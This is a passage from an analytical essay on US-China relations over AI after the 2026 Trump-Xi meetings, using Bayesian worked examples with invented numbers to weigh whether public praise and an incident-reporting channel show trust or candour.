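| American agencies keep their judgment of China | Critical assessments leaked in May and September | The same question answered before and after a meeting | Leakers choose critical reports |
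| Agencies reason from their own expertise | Little; both leaks concerned Chinese conduct | Classified estimates of China's AI plans | Officials asked about Iran, so analysts answered about Iran |

Trade interests explain the warm words particularly well. Trump wanted China to buy more from American farmers, and Ng quotes a consultant who saw political benefits in such a deal after the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections. The truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and China had shown in 2025 how much damage it could do by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many American manufacturers need. According to Axios, Xi likely saw stability as useful for modernizing his armed forces and developing technology. With these incentives, the two leaders would praise each other even if neither trusted the other.

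Public praise is weak evidence that the meetings raised Trump's trust in Xi. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of such praise was 90 percent if the meetings raised his trust and 80 percent if they changed nothing and he was only protecting the truce. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, so an observer who thought it 50 percent likely that trust had risen should raise that estimate to only about 53 percent.

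A decision that required Trump to give something up would be more informative. If he had relaxed the chip rules and told his advisers privately that Xi had given his word about military AI, his reasoning would be harder to explain by trade interests. Instead, his administration tightened the rules three days before he called Xi his friend. That counts against the idea that personal warmth governs American AI policy, but it doesn't refute the thesis, which is about beliefs, not policies.

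The history is also a reason for some patience, since Reagan changed his view of Soviet aims only after concessions that followed his first two summits. Accounts of the 2026 meetings mention no comparable Chinese concession on AI. Unless one emerges, these meetings test only whether meetings alone can change a leader's mind.

### Could expert talks narrow the gap?

Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that personal diplomacy mattered but that the September agreements also relied on working-level contacts, which could make stability more durable. A president now relies on his memory of a meeting and analysts on their files, but regular talks between specialists could also give leaders and agencies some of the same evidence about the other country.

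The incident channel is the more promising half of the agreement for this purpose, because American agencies could check the reports sent through it. Suppose they independently detect four serious incidents involving Chinese models, and Beijing reports three of them. If a candid government would report 80 percent of such incidents and a secretive one 30 percent, that record multiplies by about 5.4 the odds that Beijing is being candid. An observer who began at 50 percent would move to 84 percent. A president could understand this result without a technical briefing, and analysts could accept it without relying on his opinion of Xi.

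The calculation assumes that Beijing doesn't know which incidents Washington has already noticed. If Beijing can guess, it can report those and hide the rest, and its record will still look candid. American agencies would also have to keep their detection methods secret from Beijing. The two governments would first have to define an incident, since otherwise each could claim that an unreported one had not been serious enough to report.

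Joint work on testing would be less useful for judging intentions. If Chinese and American engineers ran the same tests on the same models, they might agree on what a model could do and how easily it escaped control. That would help prevent accidents, but it would not show what either government planned to do with a model that passed.

The choice of officials matters as much as the agenda. The first session was part of the trade consultations, and its most visible officials came from the US Treasury and China's Commerce Ministry. If the organizational expertise hypothesis is right, these officials will notice what an AI problem means for tariffs and chip sales sooner than what it means for a war. The two militaries agreed separately in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. Unless someone connects the two efforts, the trade and military officials could return home with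 different views of the other country.

Including intelligence analysts in the talks would be difficult because each side would suspect the other's analysts of spying. But analysts who had spent years meeting with their Chinese counterparts would have less reason than Stansfield Turner had to defer to a president's impressions. However, they would also form vivid impressions of their own, and might be charmed as easily as a president.
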